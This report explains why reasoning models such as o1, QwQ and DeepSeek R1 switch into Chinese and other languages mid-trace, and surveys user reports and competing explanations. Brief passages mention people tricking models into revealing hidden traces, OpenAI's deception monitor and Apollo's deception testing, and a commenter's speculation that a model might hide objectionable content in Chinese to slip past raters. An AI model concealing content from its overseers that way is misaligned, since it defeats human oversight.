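# Reasoning models that switch into Chinese and other languages while thinking: the public reports and their explanations, 2024 to 2026

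## What a reasoning trace is and how much of it outsiders can see

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words of attempts, corrections and checks. The American company OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team followed with QwQ in November, and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025. Users soon noticed that when they asked a question in English, the reasoning could change partway through into Chinese or another language, often for a few words and sometimes for much longer.

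Engineers and researchers immediately offered explanations. Some suspected that contractors in China had written the training examples, and others pointed to the many languages in the training text. Others proposed that Chinese takes fewer units of text than English, or that reinforcement learning lets the language of the reasoning drift. Judging these explanations requires knowing how a model produces text and what it is rewarded for in training. It also requires knowing what the observers were looking at, because for several of the best-known models the text on the screen was never the reasoning itself.

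A language switch is a point in a text where the language changes, not counting formulas, code and names. The prompt language is the language of the user's question. Language mixing means that a trace contains more than one language or is written in a language other than the prompt language. A trace written entirely in Chinese for an English question therefore counts as language mixing, although it contains no switch.

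### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A common English word usually takes one token, and a rare one takes several. A Chinese character or short Chinese word may also be a single token. Each model has one fixed vocabulary of tokens, with more than 100,000 entries in recent models, that covers English, Chinese, computer code and digits. The model has no internal language setting, and every token in the vocabulary is a candidate at every step.

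At each step the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, which includes the question and whatever the model has already written. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low value concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and a high value spreads it out. In a step called sampling, the software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and starts again.

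Suppose that after the words "the remainder is zero," a model assigns a probability of 70% to "so" and 0.1% to 所以, the Chinese for "so". It will then pick 所以 about once in a thousand times. Because each new word depends on the text before it, one Chinese word makes a second far more likely, and the model can continue in Chinese for a whole paragraph.

Long traces should also contain more switches than short answers, even if nothing about reasoning favours Chinese, because each token is another chance to switch. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 at every token, regardless of what came before, an answer of 300 tokens would contain at least one switch about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 0.03), and a trace of 10,000 tokens would contain one about 63% of the time. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real chances vary from token to token.

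Constrained decoding changes the model's scores before the software draws a token. The operator lists the tokens to ban, and the software sets their scores to minus infinity. This reduces their probabilities to zero and redistributes the difference among the remaining tokens. In the example above, banning tokens with Chinese characters removes 所以 and leaves "so" at just over 70%. The model itself does not change, so a researcher who controls the sampling can run it with and without Chinese and compare the results. The method suits languages with different scripts. English and French share an alphabet and many tokens, so a list of banned tokens cannot separate them cleanly.

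### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, a model is adjusted over an enormous body of text to give a higher probability to whichever token actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This rule doesn't mention language, but most documents keep to one, so a model that predicts well learns to continue in the language already on the page. Other documents mix languages, such as a Chinese programming forum full of English terms, and the model learns from these to mix languages in similar contexts. The pretrained model is called a base model. In the system card for o1, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI (2024) listed web data, open-source datasets, scientific literature and paywalled archives among the pretraining sources, but gave no breakdown by language.

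The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the base model example prompts with good responses, and the same penalty pushes it to imitate them. This stage rewards keeping to one language only as far as the examples do. The model learns to answer English questions in English if the examples do, and it would learn to work in Chinese if a batch of worked solutions paired English questions with Chinese working. The data-vendor explanation, which traces the switches to reasoning examples that contractors in China wrote, relies on this mechanism.

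In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted score. This indirectly rewards English when raters ask in English, because they will probably mark down a reply in Chinese. But the pressure applies only to the text that raters judge. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, OpenAI explained that it wanted to be able to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation, and therefore could not train user preferences onto it. The announcement did not mention language, but wanting to read English is also a user preference, so a trace exempt from preference training would presumably escape this pressure too.

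RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses questions whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes a trace and an answer, and the program returns a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version, training changes the model in proportion to

(r − b) × ∇ log p(trace, answer)

where b is the average reward on that question and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the model would have to change to make this particular text more probable. Attempts that succeed become more likely, token by token, and attempts that fail become less likely. The language of the trace appears nowhere in the formula. A trace that wanders into Chinese and reaches the right number earns as much as one that stays in English, and the update reinforces its Chinese words along with everything else. RLVR can therefore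 leave earlier habits alone, wear them away by chance, or strengthen switching if switching happens to go with right answers. A developer who wants one language has to add a term for it, as DeepSeek did with its language consistency reward, which pays the model according to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student copies the teacher's language habits, including switches between languages, unless someone filters them out first. Habits can pass from one company's model to another's this way, which is one reason companies guard their traces.

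### Who can read the trace

A trace is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's blog post of August 2026, uses the example of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) OpenAI has published. Each model writes a marker token that opens an analysis channel, then its reasoning, then a marker for the final channel, then the answer. A separate program, the parser, finds the markers and sends the reasoning and the answer to different places. Whoever runs the parser can read both, so a company that hosts its own model chooses what users see.

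OpenAI hid o1's trace from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring the trace. It said ChatGPT users would see a summary written by a model instead. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its reasoning. He also complained that developers who used o1 in their own programs, through the API, paid for reasoning tokens they could not see.

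Even Apollo Research, a professional evaluator that tested o1 for deceptive behaviour, had no access to the model's reasoning traces and used prompts to get short accounts of its reasoning. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor for deception over 102,443 traces from o1-preview. Only OpenAI could have counted any Chinese passages in those traces, and it could have done so easily.

The makers of QwQ and R1 published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run the models and read every token. DeepSeek also showed R1's full trace to ordinary users. In February 2025 OpenAI responded by giving users of its o3-mini model a longer summary. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, a company representative said the raw trace would remain hidden because it was hard to understand. An added step would simplify the summary, remove unsafe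 material and translate it into the user's native language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quoted the company presenting the translation as a benefit to non-English speakers.

Google first removed the raw traces of its Gemini models from the API but kept them for a while in AI Studio, its web workbench for developers. In May 2025 it replaced them there with summaries. Developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, replied for Google. He conceded that raw traces were useful, and said that the summary was cosmetic because the software produced it after the fact and the model still reasoned with its full trace.

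In late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the raw traces of the models they host. OpenAI gives developers a summary if they ask for one, and otherwise only a count of the reasoning tokens and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they can send back to continue a conversation. Google also returns summaries on request for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* shows that the company was already returning summaries with the Claude 4 generation. Its current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace and that a different model writes the summary. On Anthropic's newest models, developers see the summary only if they switch it on. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open gpt-oss models can see the raw trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to show end users a summary, because the trace may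 contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions.

Some people try to trick models into revealing their hidden traces. OpenAI threatened to ban some who tried this on o1, eWeek reported, and some Claude models may now refuse such requests. Text obtained this way is weak evidence about the language of the hidden trace, because outsiders have no original to compare it with and cannot rule out that the model made up a plausible one.

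### Three places where a switch can appear

Take an invented case. A user asks in English how many packs of 12 pens are needed for 100 pens.

The switch may appear in the trace itself. For example, the model writes "100 / 12 is about 8.3, 需要向上取整, so 9 packs", where the Chinese means "need to round up", and then answers "You need 9 packs." This is the best evidence an observer can have, because the model did produce those tokens, and everything it wrote afterwards depended on a text that contained them. The trace alone doesn't show whether the Chinese affected the answer, since the model might have reached 9 in English or without writing that step. OpenAI called it an open research question whether traces accurately reflect a model's thinking. Finding out whether a switch matters requires an intervention, for instance blocking the Chinese tokens and checking whether the answers get worse.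 The trace also doesn't show where the habit came from.

The switch may instead be in the summary. While the model works, the screen might show "Dividing 100 by 12, 然后向上取整" ("then rounding up"), a line written by a second model. That second model may have carried over Chinese from the trace or switched to Chinese on its own. In a system like the one OpenAI described for o3-mini, it may have mistaken the user's native language. Readers can just as easily miss a switch in the trace, because a translated summary can be in perfect English when the trace is entirely Chinese. OpenAI tested o1's summariser for disallowed content and copied training text, but neither test concerned language. It is fairly certain that a switch in Claude's summary does not affect its reasoning, since Anthropic states that the reasoning model never receives the summary. Most users who reported in January 2025 that o1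 was working in Chinese saw only the summary, so their reports call for more caution than a trace from R1.

Finally, the switch may appear in the answer, as in "You need 9 包", which ends with the Chinese word for packs. The reasoning model wrote these words itself, and any user can see them, whichever company made the model. However, users can learn little about the trace from them. The model may have reasoned in English throughout and sampled one unlikely word at the end, or the Chinese may have carried over from its reasoning. The text may also belong to the trace and have ended up in the answer by mistake. As *What Is Reasoning* points out, a model keeps its reasoning out of the answer only because it was trained to, and sometimes the separation fails.

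## September to December 2024: the first reports, from o1-preview, QwQ and an early DeepSeek model

### German entries from o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, in ChatGPT and to selected API customers. One of the earliest reports of an unexpected language came from someone who had played chess against the model. The report is in *OpenAI o1* (2024), a discussion thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. It probably dates from the first days after the release, because another comment in the thread refers to the models that came out "yesterday".

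The player wrote that o1-preview used German for its "hidden thoughts" and guessed that it had picked up the language from payment details. The player found nonsense, typing errors and ungrammatical phrases in the German, with some English and even French mixed in, and compared the text to the output of a small open-source model trained on little German or chess. o1-preview also played chess badly.

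Another user asked whether the player worked at OpenAI, since the company hid the reasoning. The player said no, and explained that anyone could open the thoughts in ChatGPT by expanding a line that read "Gedanken zu 6 Sekunden". Someone then quoted OpenAI's announcement, which said that users would see a summary written by a model. So either o1-preview was reasoning in German, or the summariser was turning its reasoning into German. One commenter guessed that the summariser was responsible, but added three question marks. Another, apparently the player, had not heard of a summariser and thought it would explain why some entries were so general.

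Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had reasoned in German, because a summariser told to use the customer's language would also have put German on the screen. The line that the player expanded literally means "thoughts on 6 seconds", apparently a clumsy translation of "Thought for 6 seconds", so ChatGPT was probably running with a German interface. The language setting is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the German as the payment details. But ChatGPT could have passed the setting to the reasoning model, the summariser or both, so switching the interface to English and seeing the German disappear would not have shown the player which of them had used it.

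The player also did not say what language the prompts were in. If the prompts were mostly chess moves, they gave both models very few cues about which language to use.

The poor quality of the German is weak evidence that it came from the summariser. A company that has to summarise every trace has a reason to use a small, cheap model, and the text reminded the player of one. However, the trace itself could have been just as untidy, because OpenAI had decided not to train user preferences onto it. OpenAI later described a translation step for o3-mini, which makes the summariser a more likely source, but that was a different model, five months afterwards.

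### Chinese words in DeepSeek's preview model

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek announced R1-Lite-Preview, a preview of its first reasoning model (SiliconANGLE, *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek’s newest model surpasses OpenAI’s o1 in ‘reasoning’ tasks*, 2024). People could use it through DeepSeek's chatbot. Unlike o1-preview, it displayed its reasoning steps, a difference that *Reasoning Revealed* highlighted. According to a LessWrong user, DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day, while OpenAI gave paying subscribers 30 o1-preview messages a week.

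In the thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), the same user described the reasoning as clear, readable English with an occasional Chinese character. The user considered this good news and saw no sign yet of "optimized alien gibberish". Some people in AI safety worry that training will push reasoning traces into a private shorthand that no human can follow.

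Another reader, who had tried a few questions without seeing any Chinese characters, found them "potentially worrying" and asked whether they made sense in context. One user replied with an estimate that they appeared in 10–20% of the reasoning traces. This user had mostly asked questions that touch on whether a model knows it is an AI, and did not know whether the long traces from hard problems contained more or less Chinese. The user did not say how many traces they had seen, so the percentage is a rough personal estimate.

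The same reply gave four examples, which the user had translated with a GPT model. Three were short phrases meaning "admitting to being an AI", "mistakenly think" and "functional scope". The fourth was a sentence comparing the situation to seeing a lifelike robot and understanding that a program controls it. All four seemed to be direct translations of the English that belonged there, and the user found no passage that looked unrelated to the rest of the response. A second reply described one case that a friend had come across, in which a Chinese verb replaced the right English verb in the middle of an English sentence.

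These observations are better evidence than the German entries because DeepSeek showed the reasoning itself. Outsiders could not yet check the company's claim that the display was unedited, because it had promised the model's weights but not published them.

The thread also contains some of the first attempts to explain the behaviour. The user whose friend had seen the Chinese verb compared it to speaking Hungarian with friends and using an English word when it comes to mind more readily. Another user was not surprised that language models did this, having attended European Commission consultations on standards and regulation where speakers often used an English word in a sentence in another language because they could not think of the right one. The comparison fits the examples, in which Chinese and English words with the same meaning seem to have been alternatives for the same place in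 the sentence. It explains the cause less well. A person uses a foreign word because the usual one won't come to mind, but a model scores every word in its vocabulary at every step, and "mistakenly think" is an ordinary English phrase.

One commenter suggested that a model trained on human ratings could learn to hide objectionable content in Chinese, because raters may assume that a Chinese character they cannot read is harmless. Old books that put their obscene passages in Latin are a loose precedent, and they were almost certainly in the training text. The commenter's explanation would require raters to have read and scored the text in question. OpenAI had said that it kept user preferences out of the training of o1's trace, and nothing in the thread shows whether raters scored DeepSeek's traces. The translated examples don't support the explanation either, since they contain nothing objectionable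 and the longest is an ordinary comparison with a robot.

Two replies reported language switching in OpenAI's models. One user remembered seeing Chinese, Japanese and other languages in o1's reasoning, usually for an entire paragraph rather than a single word, and the paragraphs seemed to make sense in translation. Another saw foreign text in o1-preview "all the time", including occasional French, which had also appeared among the chess player's German entries. If these replies are as old as the comments around them, users had noticed Chinese in o1's displayed reasoning several weeks before the wave of reports in January 2025.

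The users called what they saw o1's reasoning trace, but ChatGPT showed them a summary. This may explain why they saw longer foreign passages than DeepSeek's users, who were reading the model's own words and saw single words change. A summariser writes in short paragraphs, so a wrong choice of language could easily affect a whole paragraph. It is also possible that o1's hidden trace contained long foreign passages and that the summariser kept their language.

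### QwQ's model card

Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview a week after DeepSeek's announcement and warned users about language switching in the model card, the model's documentation page on Hugging Face. The edit history of Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* (2024) shows that the team worded the warning four different ways on 27 November. Every version listed it first among the model's limitations, ahead of circular reasoning, safety and uneven performance.

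Qwen first wrote one sentence under the heading "Code Switching", the linguists' term for moving between languages within a conversation: "There may be instances of mixed languages in responses." It then expanded this to three sentences, which covered the mixing of English with other languages but also "technical language variations", such as inconsistent technical terminology. A model that calls the same thing a "list" in one line and an "array" in the next would fit that description without switching languages, so counting such cases would show far more mixing than users were complaining about.

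The longer text also contained the only explanation that a developer offered in these first months. Qwen wrote that the mixing "reflects the model's broad knowledge base". This resembles the later argument that models switch languages because their training text contains many of them. But Qwen described no test, and the same edit attributed the model's circular reasoning to an "attempt at thorough analysis". In both cases the team seems to have been describing a fault favorably, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the model mixed languages.

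In the next edit, Qwen cut the explanation and the technical variations. In the last edit that day, it also removed the word "occasionally". The remaining warning was that the model may mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly, which reduces clarity. The card still has this wording. It doesn't include a cause for the switches or their frequency, which researchers did not measure until 2025.

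The first two versions described the mixing as occurring in the model's "responses", a word that covers both reasoning and answers. Qwen's sample code for the model prints its whole output as one block of text, without separating the reasoning from the final answer, so a user who saw Chinese on the screen could be looking at either.

### What QwQ's first users saw

The earliest dated report from a QwQ user appeared on the same day as the card. In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) described giving a downloaded copy of the model three prompts in English. It counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly, in English. It apparently also used English to answer a request for a Python function that loads a data file into a database. When Willison asked for SVG image code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, the model replied in Simplified Chinese.

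The Chinese text was reasoning about the task. It began by restating the request, said it sounded interesting, and said the first step was to find out what SVG is. The model wrote continuously for 227 seconds before it finished the drawing, which Willison thought was pretty good. He didn't explain the use of Chinese. Because the text was in Chinese from its opening words, this is a case of language mixing without a reported switch, and it differs from the single words in DeepSeek's traces. It happened on one of three prompts, each apparently run once, which is almost no evidence of how often the model did this.

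Other users reported Chinese in non-English conversations. In *Adds Chinese characters to responses*, maxbenk posted the model's Russian reply about the Japanese art of folding kimonos. The reply ended with the stray character 桷, an uncommon word for a roof rafter. This report is the sixteenth discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, so it must date from between 28 November 2024, when the twelfth (imoc's *Nice name QAQ*) opened, and 1 December, when the thirty-first (cumanpc's *Update README.md*) opened.

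maxbenk wanted to know how to keep the model strictly to Russian. Another user recommended setting min_p, an option in the sampling software, to 0.01. With this setting the software discards every token whose probability is less than a hundredth of the leading token's. In the earlier example, with "so" at 70% and 所以 at 0.1%, the cut-off would be 0.7% and the Chinese word could no longer appear. The setting should remove switches that come from an unlucky draw among very improbable words.

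The setting didn't stop the switching. The next reply greeted maxbenk in Russian, began the question "How can I help you?" with the Russian word for "how" and continued in Chinese, apart from the English word "assistance". If the setting took effect, the first Chinese token must have had at least a hundredth of the probability of the leading candidate. The model would then have assigned Chinese a non-negligible probability partway through a Russian sentence, which a little bad luck in sampling does not explain.

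Someone also suggested telling the model to answer only in Russian. maxbenk had already changed the instructions and posted the result, a joke whose question starts in Russian and ends in Chinese ("Why do programmers like living in tall buildings?") and whose punchline is partly in English. These replies were short and conversational, with no visible reasoning, so the Chinese was in the answers themselves. Users could read the model's own words, and the switches happened without a long chain of reasoning.

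One participant blamed the training data, writing that "the dataset is too mixed up." This is the simplest form of the multilingual-data explanation. The participant had also seen single foreign characters replace English words of the same meaning in replies, but gave no evidence for the explanation beyond the switching itself.

One participant in the discussion reported that the same model handled Russian perfectly on Hugging Face's own chat site, and a user who wrote in Vietnamese said that Chinese characters appeared in the replies they got elsewhere but not in those on the site. The training data was the same in both places, so how people ran the model must also have mattered, unless the users just had better luck on the site. The site may have used different instructions or sampling settings.

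Compression is another possible cause. Willison's download was 20 gigabytes, or about 5 bits for each of the model's 32.5 billion parameters, where 16 is common. imoc was planning a 4.7-bit copy. Storing the weights this coarsely slightly changes the score of every token and might make a foreign word more likely. But none of these users compared a compressed copy with the original under the same settings. Compression can hardly be the whole cause, since Qwen had reported the mixing in its own model.

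### Language confusion in earlier chat models

The user who recommended min_p said it "used to work well" for the Qwen 1.5 models, an earlier generation from the same company. Since the advice was about keeping Chinese out of Russian replies, it implies that the older models had a similar fault, though the user didn't describe it. In the DeepSeek thread, a commenter recalled language models in general putting a single Chinese word into English text, which a dictionary showed to be the right word. Neither commenter linked the behaviour to reasoning.

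This matters for QwQ because Qwen built it from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with no separate reasoning stage. QwQ may have inherited some of its switching from that model. The additional training may also have made it less likely to keep to the user's language, since the team had optimised it only for tasks such as code and mathematics, according to the model card's original wording. The card listed English as the only language, so people who wrote in Russian or Vietnamese were using QwQ outside its declared range.

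In an ordinary chat model, a stray Chinese word was a flaw in the reply. With DeepSeek's preview and QwQ, readers could see Chinese in the reasoning before the reply, sometimes throughout it, and could ask whether the model was using Chinese to think. Finding out whether the reasoning training had made switching more frequent would have required giving the same prompts to QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and counting the switches in each. None of the users in these discussions reported doing so.

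## January 2025: users see o1 thinking in Chinese, and experts offer explanations

### The posts

On 5 January 2025, a month after OpenAI replaced o1-preview with the full version of o1, an X user called Nero wrote "uhmm, why is my gpt o1 thinking in chinese, lol" and tagged OpenAI and ChatGPT. Nero got no reply, according to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*. On 9 January Rishab Jain asked the same question about o1 pro, a mode that uses more computing power for each answer. Jain added that no part of the conversation, which was at least five messages long, was in Chinese, and suspected "training data influence".

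Jain's detail rules out the simplest cause, that the user had brought Chinese into the conversation. It doesn't rule out others, such as the account's language settings, which Jain didn't mention.

TechSpot described a common pattern in which o1 began reasoning in English, switched to Chinese, Persian or another language, and gave its final answer in English. Users saw this on tasks that ranged from simple counting to complex problems. Gizmodo reported both Mandarin and Cantonese but gave no example. Most Cantonese speakers write standard Chinese, so a reader could seldom tell the two apart on a screen.

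The technology news site TechCrunch published an article on 14 January, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* reproduces long passages of it. TechCrunch reported that o1 had used Chinese and Persian for English questions, and mentioned Hindi and Thai in an objection to one of the explanations.

All these users were reading a summary of o1's reasoning, although neither Gizmodo nor TechSpot said so. The German that the chess player saw in September could have come from a language setting, which would normally apply from the first line. In January, the summaries started in English and changed language partway through. Either the reasoning itself changed language and the summariser followed it, or the summariser switched on its own. The first explanation is more likely, because people had by then seen Chinese directly in the reasoning of DeepSeek's preview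 and QwQ, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

### No measured rate

Nobody outside OpenAI published a measurement of how often o1 switched languages. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on 9 January that the latest models "often" switch to Chinese in the middle of hard reasoning, but he gave no count. A LessWrong user's November estimate of 10–20% was a personal impression of DeepSeek's model.

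The number of posts can't show how often o1 switched languages, because outsiders did not know how many conversations had contained no foreign text. The posts were also a skewed sample, since English speakers notice Chinese characters at once but can mistake a stray French word for an English one. After Jain's post circulated, other users also had a reason to open the reasoning display and post what they found.

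A subscriber could have measured how often the display changed language by sending o1 a fixed list of English questions. If 300 questions produced no foreign text, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since a 1% rate would give that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Finding out which languages o1 favoured would have taken far more questions. At a rate of 1%, 300 questions yield about three switches, too few to tell whether Chinese outnumbers Hindi. Collecting a hundred switches would take about 10,000 questions, and ChatGPT limited how many o1 messages most subscribers could send.

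In the o1 system card, OpenAI published a few excerpts from o1's reasoning, with short descriptions in place of some passages. In one excerpt, the user had asked for a study plan, apparently to apply to a Chinese university. The printed reasoning is in clumsy English and contains no Chinese. OpenAI chose the excerpts to illustrate deception, so they don't show how often o1 switched languages.

### OpenAI's response

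OpenAI had not explained the behaviour when TechCrunch published its article. TechSpot found no official statement, and Gizmodo asked the company for comment but got no immediate explanation. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the January reports since, although it soon changed what users saw.

OpenAI told eWeek that in February it added a step that translates the summary of o3-mini's reasoning into the user's native language. On 7 February Mezha (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, quoted OpenAI as saying that o3-mini could "think freely" and then organise its thoughts into more detailed summaries. This suggests that OpenAI meant to make the displayed reasoning clearer without changing the underlying trace. With translation, English speakers should see English whatever the language of the trace, so a drop in complaints about Chinese would not show that the model had stopped using it.

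### Bought reasoning examples

In a post on 9 January, Xiao attributed o1's switching to data vendors. He wrote that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside companies for PhD-level reasoning data in science, mathematics and coding, and that many of these companies are in China "for expert labor availability and cost reasons." He called the switching an example of "Chinese linguistic influence on reasoning".

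If o1 learned to write Chinese from such examples, its switches should be overwhelmingly into Chinese. They should cluster in science, mathematics and coding, and be rare in everyday requests, such as for a recipe. Anthropic's models should also switch into Chinese if the company bought the same kind of data. Most importantly, a model trained without any bought reasoning examples should not switch into Chinese for this reason. If such a model switches as often as the others, the explanation is unnecessary.

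The January reports fit these predictions only loosely. Users mentioned Chinese most, but TechCrunch also reported Persian. TechSpot's simple counting tasks are well below PhD level, although a model could carry a habit from hard problems over to easy ones. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) later gave some support to Xiao's remark about hard reasoning, reporting slightly more mixing per token in longer traces. But several of the other explanations also predict more switching on hard problems.

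The explanation also doesn't show how examples bought in English would teach a model to switch into Chinese. A company buying them has good reason to check the language, and whole paragraphs of Chinese would be easy to catch. Contractors might have left a few Chinese words in their notes, or written English with Chinese turns of phrase. A model that imitated those turns of phrase would produce similar English, not Chinese characters.

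Xiao worked for a competitor of OpenAI and offered no documents or examples in the quoted posts. His premise about the market for reasoning data may well be right, since people in the industry would know who sells it, but that doesn't show what o1 was trained on. OpenAI's description of its pretraining data in the system card lists data from partners and custom datasets "developed in-house". It doesn't mention labelling companies or give the sources of any worked solutions that OpenAI used after pretraining.

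### Chinese datasets and multilingual text

On 10 January, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, suggested a different explanation. He asked whether the switching might come from companies with closed models using open-source AI, "like open-source datasets", at a time when Chinese developers dominated the field. He added that whoever wins in open-source AI will have massive influence on the future of AI. His post was as much about the importance of his own company's field as about explaining o1.

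TechCrunch reported this as a reference to training datasets that contain a lot of Chinese characters. That is a broader claim than Delangue's, and it leads to different expectations. If a particular set of files causes the switches, as in Delangue's version, the model should switch into Chinese, and it should stop if a developer retrains it without those files. If the cause is the overall mixture of languages in the training text, as in TechCrunch's version, a model should switch into many languages, roughly in proportion to each language's share of that text.

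OpenAI's own account lends some support to Delangue's explanation. The company listed open-source datasets among o1's pretraining sources and named "reasoning data" as a key component of the public material, but it did not identify the datasets or their origin. The training data probably did not include the output of Chinese reasoning models, because DeepSeek announced its preview on 20 November 2024, only 15 days before OpenAI released o1, and users seem to have been reporting Chinese in o1's displayed reasoning around the time of that announcement. If Chinese open-source material caused the switching, it was probably of an older kind.

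Gizmodo called the broader version "the obvious answer." It easily explains the switches into Persian, and it fits the Russian conversations in which QwQ put Chinese into short replies with no visible reasoning. But it applies equally to ordinary chat models, which developers also train on text in many languages, so it doesn't explain why the switches became conspicuous in reasoning models. One possible reason is that reasoning models write longer texts, which give them more chances to switch. Another is that developers didn't push the traces towards the reader's language as they did the answers. With these additions, the explanation predicts that the base model will already switch occasionally when it writes long solutions, before anyone trains it to reason. Researchers can test this on open models.

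### "It's all just text to it"

TechCrunch also interviewed Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta. "The model doesn't know what language is, or that languages are different," he said. "It's all just text to it." TechCrunch and TechSpot both presented the remark as support for the idea that o1 picks whichever language is most efficient, although the quote doesn't mention efficiency.

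Guzdial's remark is accurate in one respect, since the model has a single vocabulary for all languages. If this were the whole explanation, Chinese words should appear where they mean the same as the English words they replace, as in the examples from DeepSeek's preview. The model should also switch into any language it has learned, on any subject, and asking the same question again should often produce a switch in a different place or none at all.

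If o1 literally made no distinction between languages, however, it would have mixed them constantly. Instead, it mostly wrote English for English questions. A small test by a Slashdot commenter illustrates how a model can keep languages apart. The commenter asked ChatGPT's 4o mini model in French to describe a lion, then replaced the French words with English ones. The replies stayed in French until every word of the question was English, so even "Can you describe un lion?" got an answer in French. When the foreign words formed a phrase that English speakers know, as in a question about the meaning of "je ne sais quoi", the replies were in English except for one that used both languages.

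The commenter guessed that a crude detector identifies the question's language, that the software forces the answer into that language, and that the intermediate text sometimes drifts because the detector is unreliable. If so, o1 should have switched mainly after questions containing some foreign text. Jain's conversation is a counterexample, since none of its messages contained Chinese. A separate detector isn't needed to explain the lion test, since a model that has learned how people reply to mixed-language questions could behave the same way.

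Raj Mehta, whom Gizmodo described as an online commentator, started from a similar idea. He wrote that models like o1 operate in a shared latent space, meaning that the numbers a model computes internally represent concepts that are not tied to one language. The model might then reason in whichever language "maps most efficiently to the problem at hand." These two claims lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher blocks Chinese tokens. If the concepts are the same in every language, the answers should hardly change, because the model can express the same step in English. If some languages suit some problems better, the model should get fewer answers right.

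TechCrunch also mentioned, in brackets, that o1 might be hallucinating. Hallucination normally means producing false or invented content, and a correct Chinese word in an English sentence isn't false. If o1 was producing nonsense, the foreign passages should have made no sense in context to readers of Chinese. But the examples that people had translated from DeepSeek's preview did make sense, and one user said in November that the foreign paragraphs o1 displayed did too.

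### A language for each subject

In a post on 13 January, Tiezhen Wang, a software engineer at Hugging Face, offered an explanation based on his own experience. He wrote that he prefers to do mathematics in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable, "which makes calculations crisp and efficient." He automatically switches to English for topics like unconscious bias because he first learned about them in English.

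TechCrunch reported that Wang agreed with Guzdial, but their remarks lead to different expectations. If all text is alike to the model, the subject of a question should not affect the language of the reasoning. If the model associates subjects with the languages they appeared in during training, the language should depend consistently on the subject. Arithmetic should then produce Chinese more often than a question about workplace prejudice does, and repeating a question should tend to produce the same language. A subject that appeared mostly in Persian in the training text should produce Persian. The pattern should also differ between models trained on different collections of text.

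Only one of Wang's two examples applies to a language model. Syllables matter to someone who speaks or mutters numbers, though the gain on a single digit is small because "seven" and "zero" are the only English digits with more than one syllable. A model usually writes numbers as numerals, and "27" takes the same tokens in a Chinese sentence as in an English one. But a model, like a person, can learn about a topic mostly in one language. If most discussions of a theorem in its training text are in Chinese, the model may give Chinese words a higher probability when the theorem comes up.

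The January reports can't be used to test this, because users posted which language they saw but rarely what they had asked. TechSpot's range of tasks, from counting to complex problems, is too broad to show a link with any subject. Testing for a link would require comparing how often each language appears across many prompts per subject, all in English.

### Fewer tokens

Rohan Paul, an AI engineer, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the most probable explanations were that certain languages "might offer tokenization efficiencies or easier mappings for specific problem types." Tokenization is the splitting of text into tokens, the units a model processes. Paul thought Chinese could give o1 "more optimized computation paths".

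According to the tokenization explanation, a piece of reasoning takes fewer tokens in Chinese than in English, and o1 switches to save them. A Slashdot commenter similarly argued that a single Chinese character can stand for a specific concept, whereas English needs "10 times as much verbosity". Another replied, correctly, that nobody can compare the efficiency of languages without analysing the vocabulary of the model in question. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) later pointed out that tokenizers split text into pieces of words, so fewer characters do not automatically mean fewer tokens.

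Saving tokens could explain the switching only if training rewarded shorter traces. The simplest form of RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether the trace took 500 tokens or 5,000. Shorter traces have an advantage if the developer penalises length, or if it cuts off traces at a limit, because a shorter trace is more likely to reach an answer before the cutoff. If this explanation is right, models should switch more when they are under more pressure to be brief, and they should favour languages that their tokenizers encode in fewer tokens. Chinese passages should also use fewer tokens than English passages that do the same reasoning.

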